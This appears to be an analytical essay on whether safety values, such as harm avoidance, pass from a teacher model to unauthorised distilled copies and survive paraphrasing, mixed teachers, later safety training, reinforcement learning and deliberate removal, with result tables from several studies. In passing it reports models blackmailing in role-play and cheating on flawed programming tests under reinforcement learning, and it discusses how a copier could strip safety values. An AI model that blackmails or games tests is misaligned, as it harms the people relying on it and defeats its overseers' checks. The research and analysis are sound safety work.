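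Careful choices given without reasons are the most common way a teacher's values appear in a copy's training data, and also the most ambiguous. Anthropic's examples without explanations taught Claude little, yet the copies in *Imprinting* changed their decisions after training on science answers that gave no reasons for avoiding harm. Nobody has compared the two kinds of data on the same copy. The mixture of tasks in ordinary data might be an advantage. When Google DeepMind's team trained Gemini only on questions that needed clarification, the model began to ask for clarification of "What is 1+1?". A copy trained on answers in which the teacher sorts a thousand lists without comment and then pauses over a deletion has a better chance of learning when to be careful.

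Self-descriptions would be rare in a coding assistant's answers, since few people ask it about its values, and chats seem to teach them less well than documents do. But a copy might still get them from the web. Anthropic publishes its constitution, and people discuss it online, so a later base model may already have been trained on text explaining why Claude is supposed to avoid harm. Training on Claude's answers could then have the same role as training on the cheese chats, with the reasons coming from the web. The model that called itself Claude after training on anonymous answers shows that a base model can link a style to a name from its earlier training data. But its counterpart still gave its original view on Taiwan, and no experiment has shown that a copy which links its teacher's style to a name will also act on the teacher's published values.

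## Can a copier undo what was passed on?

Copiers usually do more than train a copy on a teacher's answers before releasing it. They may have another model rewrite the answers first, mix them with answers from other teachers, and train the copy further afterwards. Copiers who are indifferent to the teacher's values do these things to get a better product, but they might remove those values by accident.

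### Rewriting the answers

Some copiers clean up the answers they collect, as Anthropic says Zhipu did with Claude's reasoning. *Imprinting* tested whether a similar step removes a teacher's disposition. The researchers had three small models paraphrase the Qwen teachers' answers, kept only the questions for which every paraphrase was still correct, and trained new copies on those paraphrases.

Copies of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often than copies of the harm-accepting teacher, whichever model did the rewriting. The table gives this lead in percentage points when Ministral or Granite did the rewriting. It also gives the lead over copies of the unaltered teacher, which better measures what a developer gains by training a teacher to be careful.

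| Copy's base model | Rewriter | Lead over copy of harm-accepting teacher | Lead over copy of unaltered teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 27.7 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral-8B | 17.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B | 26.5 | −7.2 |
| Ministral-8B | None | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| Ministral-8B | Ministral-8B | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Ministral-8B | Granite-4.1-8B | 14.2 | −4.9 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 23.5 | 6.9 |
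| Granite-4.1-8B | Ministral-8B | 14.7 | 4.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Granite-4.1-8B | 7.3 | −4.9 |

After rewriting, copies of the harm-avoiding teacher still did better than copies of the harm-accepting one, but often no better than copies of the unaltered teacher. When Granite did the rewriting, all three copies of the harm-avoiding teacher did slightly worse than copies of the unaltered teacher. The remaining gap came from the harm-accepting teacher, whose Qwen2.5 copy was 34 points behind the unaltered teacher's. A difference of five points could be chance, since a new random seed sometimes changed the original gaps by more than that. Rewriting by Qwen2.5 preserved more of the harm-avoiding teacher's advantage, leaving its Granite copy 11 points ahead of the unaltered teacher's.

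The rewriter itself also influenced the copy. Without rewriting, the Qwen2.5 copy of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm in 58.7% of scenarios. With Ministral's rewriting, the rate was about 25%, lower than Qwen2.5's rate of about 35% before any copying. A developer could therefore pass on a measurable difference and still end up with a copy that is less careful than its base model.

These edits were light, and more than 90% of the words on which the two teachers had differed were still there after Qwen2.5 rewrote the answers. Heavier rewriting might remove more. Paraphrasing into clipped English, for example, stopped most models from calling themselves Claude. The answers in *Imprinting* also contained no explanations of why the teacher avoided harm. A faithful paraphrase would probably keep such an explanation, but a copier who asked for shorter answers could easily lose it.

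### Answers from other teachers

The accused companies allegedly collected answers from several US models, so one careful teacher may supply only part of a copy's training data. *Imprinting* tested the effect of mixing teachers by replacing some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unaltered teacher's. Replacing a quarter of them raised the Qwen2.5 copy's harm avoidance from 31.0% to 39.3%, more than halfway to the 45.6% of a copy trained only on the unaltered teacher's answers. With half replaced, the Qwen2.5 copy no longer differed significantly from the copy trained only on the unaltered teacher's answers. The Granite copy reached that point only when three quarters were replaced.

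The researchers didn't repeat the test with the harm-avoiding teacher. If its influence fades in the same way, a harm-avoiding teacher that supplied a quarter of the data might have no detectable effect.

A much smaller number of answers can matter if they are on the right subject. In Google DeepMind's study, deleting the questions that involved dates or role-play had barely changed the copy. The researchers also kept those questions but replaced the answers with other models' answers. Replacing the answers that mentioned dates, about 7% of the data, removed the copy's doubts about the year. Replacing those that involved role-play, about 5%, removed its tendency to blackmail.

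The independent researcher who had passed Qwen's false denials about China to a Llama model got a similar result. He wrote 660 questions on Chinese subjects and added them to the original 20,000. The copy's rate of false denials fell from over 30% to about 5% when an honest Gemma model answered the new questions, but rose to 48% when Qwen answered them. In his blackmail experiment, replacing 844 role-play answers cut the copy's blackmail rate from 26% to 8.7%.

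All of these replacements removed bad traits, but the likely explanation applies equally to good ones. If a copier deletes the teacher's answers on a subject, the copy generalises from the closest remaining answers, which still come from the same teacher. If the copier replaces them with another teacher's answers, the copy learns directly from examples of different behaviour.

A copier could take most of its answers from a careful teacher but get those on medicines, chemicals and computer security from a careless one. The careful teacher's values would show most clearly on those subjects. A copier could easily divide the work this way without thinking about values. Zhipu has already switched teachers for cybersecurity.

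The same results are more encouraging when a copier only filters the answers it trains on. If a company deleted every answer mentioning danger to make its assistant less preachy, the assistant would probably still have much of the original model's disposition.

Baines and colleagues provide direct evidence that good and bad motives can both be fragile, since 2% of contrary examples weakened both the model's motive to share work fairly and its motive to minimise cost. Its remaining fairness also became more sensitive to price. The model had kept choosing the crew that the charter required even as that crew became more expensive, but after those examples it did so much less often as the extra cost rose. A copy with a weakened aversion to harm might likewise seem careful in easy cases but give way when avoiding harm means giving up a lot.

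### Further training on examples

A copier may also give the copy safety training. *Imprinting* tested two kinds on copies of the unaltered and harm-accepting teachers. In preference optimisation, the copy is trained on pairs of answers to favour the one marked as safer. In supervised safety training, it learns to reproduce responses from a safety data set. Both used the same 5,000 prompts. The table shows how often the copies avoided harm.

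| Copy's base model | Teacher | Before further training | After preference optimisation | After supervised safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unaltered | 45.6% | 52.1% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 39.3% | 3.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Unaltered | 44.7% | 72.5% | 7.6% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1% | 65.5% | 4.1% |

Preference optimisation made every copy more careful but didn't erase the teacher's influence. In Qwen2.5 the gap hardly changed, while in Granite it shrank from 17 points to 7. The harm-avoiding teacher's copies didn't go through this training, so the experiment shows only that a bad teacher's effects can last. A good teacher's effects might last too, or later training might make them irrelevant by bringing every copy to a similar level.

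The supervised training nearly eliminated harm avoidance in the Qwen2.5 copies, raised their compliance with HarmBench requests from about 21% to 60%, and lowered their scores on a test of science questions by 13 to 15 points. The copies could still answer clearly, since they took the practical option in 99% of the scenarios where only property was at risk. The cause is unclear, and other safety data might not have this effect. But a well-meaning copier could have removed an inherited disposition this way without noticing, especially if they tested only whether the model still sounded safe.

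Later training can do damage even when it doesn't concern safety. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied a Qwen model trained on Claude's reasoning and answers. The answers applied a philosophy of impermanence, meant to make a model less concerned with its own survival. This training made Qwen less likely to do harm to protect itself, but also lowered its score on GPQA, a difficult science test.

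Training the model afterwards on Qwen's own answers to ordinary instructions restored the science score but weakened the new behaviour. Mixing the same kind of answers into the training from the start preserved both the score and the behaviour. A copier who noticed that copying had damaged its model might well repair it with later training, which would also undo some of the teacher's influence. The behaviour also survived later harmless training better in models first trained on documents about the philosophy, but an unauthorised copier normally has only the teacher's answers.

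*Can Native Safety Travel?* tested whether safety lasts longer if the teacher learned it early. The teacher was a small model whose developers had built safety into its earliest training text, for example by rewriting dangerous web pages as safe ones. The researchers passed this safety to other models using prompts from the same material. They then trained the copies on school mathematics and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complied with.

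| Model | Before mathematics | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Copy that wrote its own answers while the teacher scored them | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Copy trained on answers the teacher wrote | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Same base model with ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% |

Before training on mathematics, the two copies looked almost equally safe. Afterwards, the copy that had learned from the teacher's own writing was no better than a model with ordinary safety training, even though it had learned from the teacher's full token probabilities, which people who copy closed models can't see. The more durable method, on-policy distillation, also worked on larger Llama models, though less well. After the mathematics training, the three-billion-parameter Llama copy complied with 11.6% of requests, compared with 18.7% for the model with ordinary safety training.

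This experiment measured compliance with harmful requests, and a general disposition might last longer. The result is still discouraging for the proposal, because an indifferent copier is likely to use the less durable method and then train on this kind of mathematics.

### Reinforcement learning after copying

Companies that want a strong reasoning model usually add reinforcement learning that rewards correct solutions. Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning after copying can overcome some defences against distillation, but no one seems to have tested its effect on values or other dispositions that a copy took from its teacher. The nearest evidence comes from models whose developers trained the values in directly.

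Baines and colleagues also ran their crew experiment with reinforcement learning instead of worked examples. After worked examples, the model that had read the charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than a control model. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. Both models then chose the cheapest crew more than half the time, even though the reward had never favoured price over the charter. The charter kept more of its influence on models that reasoned before answering.

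Reinforcement learning can also reward bad behaviour by accident. If the automatic tests for a programming task are flawed, a model may earn the reward by cheating. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on such tasks, along with versions of it whose constitution forbade cheating on tests. On one set of held-out programming tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The versions with the constitution learned to cheat too, even when the researchers also rewarded them for following the constitution in ordinary conversations.

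Their training in character still helped on short writing tasks unlike the programming, where these versions cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same reinforcement learning. This suggests that later rewards may weaken a value in one kind of work more than in others. All the programming tasks in the experiment allowed cheating, so the pressure to cheat was greater than a copier would normally apply by accident.

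### Copies of copies

Companies also train new models on answers from their earlier ones, so a trait may have to persist through several rounds of copying. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a preference for owls through ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same Qwen model, trained only on number sequences from the previous generation. The first teacher mentioned owls in every test answer. Its copy mentioned them in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original Qwen model never mentioned them in 300 attempts.

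The trait lasted surprisingly well, but the conditions were favourable. The teacher and copy always shared a base model, and the researchers chose two of the three starting teachers for producing plenty of usable data.

The preference also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. When Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's default system prompt, the tenth-generation copies stopped mentioning owls, although a measure of their internal activity still showed a trace of the preference on every test question. A company that sells a copy as its own product will almost certainly write a new system prompt, which could be enough to hide other inherited traits if they behave like this one.

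### A copier who wants the values gone

A copy's values exist only in its weights, which the copier controls. Training can make either careful or reckless outputs more likely. If the copy still refuses some harmful requests, the copier can keep retraining and testing it, and the teacher's developer can't see this or intervene. The developer can therefore make removing a value slower or more expensive, but not impossible. Removal would be more expensive if the model's abilities depended on its values. Wei and Shu hope to achieve this, but they have not tested their design.

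Some values last longer than others under further training. Jagadeesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits in a model, then trained it to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. Its scores on alignment tests fell less than those of a model given the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the researchers had trained the traits in directly, and they say more work is needed to establish why the traits lasted.

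*It's Just a Small Weapon* found that a constitution delayed the effect of training that rewarded harmful answers to one type of request, but gave no lasting protection. Halfway through the training, the versions with a constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model. By the end, the rates were about the same. A version whose constitution had no rule against harm resisted for about as long, so that rule doesn't explain the delay. The versions with a constitution still mentioned their rules in their reasoning. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that the rules didn't cover the request, compared with 34% for the original model.

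In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, the copy had only a small advantage over a model with ordinary safety training when harmful examples made up 10% of the later training data. The copy complied with 51.0% of harmful requests and the other model with 57.4%. At 20%, the advantage disappeared. The teacher complied with only 23.2% even at 20%, so copying had passed on its good behaviour but not all of its resistance to change.

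A hostile copier can also try to keep the values out during training, perhaps with tools that others built to block bad traits. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a training procedure that cut the average transfer of animal preferences to a small Gemma model from 13.3 points to 4.1. Across the models tested, gains in mathematics stayed close to those from normal training. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that can identify and prevent hidden transfer without harming task performance. A broad disposition that shows in visible choices may be harder to separate from the skill being copied, but no one has a reason to make these tools work only on bad traits.

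### If most copiers are indifferent

People who believe the accusations generally think the copiers are rival companies that want the best possible model. Such a company has little reason to spend money removing a trait that its customers like or don't notice. If a teacher's aversion to harm survives the company's normal training, it will reach everyone who uses the product. The aversion could matter most when the copy works as an agent and nobody has asked for anything harmful, as in the choice between faster and safer delivery routes in *Imprinting*.

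The proposal also doesn't need the copier's agreement. A developer can't make a foreign competitor adopt safety standards, but it can decide how its own model answers. Those values would be a default, which can do a lot of good even if anyone can change it. A determined person could remove them, but on this view that doesn't count against the proposal, because the same person could remove the safeguards from any open model.

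The case against is that most of the harm may come from a minority of copiers. Suppose copies whose makers left the inherited values alone would account for a share $w$ of all harm from copies, and the values prevent a fraction $r$ of that share. Total harm then falls by a fraction $wr$. If 95% of copiers are indifferent but their models cause only 20% of the harm, and inherited values prevent a quarter of that, total harm falls by 5%. If their models cause 80% of the harm, it falls by 20%. People who worry mainly about accidents will expect $w$ to be high, and those more worried about terrorists and criminals will expect it to be low.

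The values may also not last long, even if the company that made the copy is indifferent to them. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can download them and try to remove the values, and one person who succeeds can share the altered version with thousands of others. The company may also stop being indifferent if it starts losing customers because of the values.

Another objection is that a copier's own safety training might achieve more than changing the teacher. In *Imprinting*, preference optimisation raised the harm avoidance of the unaltered teacher's Granite copy by 28 points, while learning from the harm-avoiding teacher instead raised it by only 7. In Qwen2.5, the harm-avoiding teacher did more, adding 13 points compared with 7 from preference optimisation. Persuading copiers to do some safety training could therefore be more useful than changing the teacher, at least for some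 models, but an indifferent copier may never do it.
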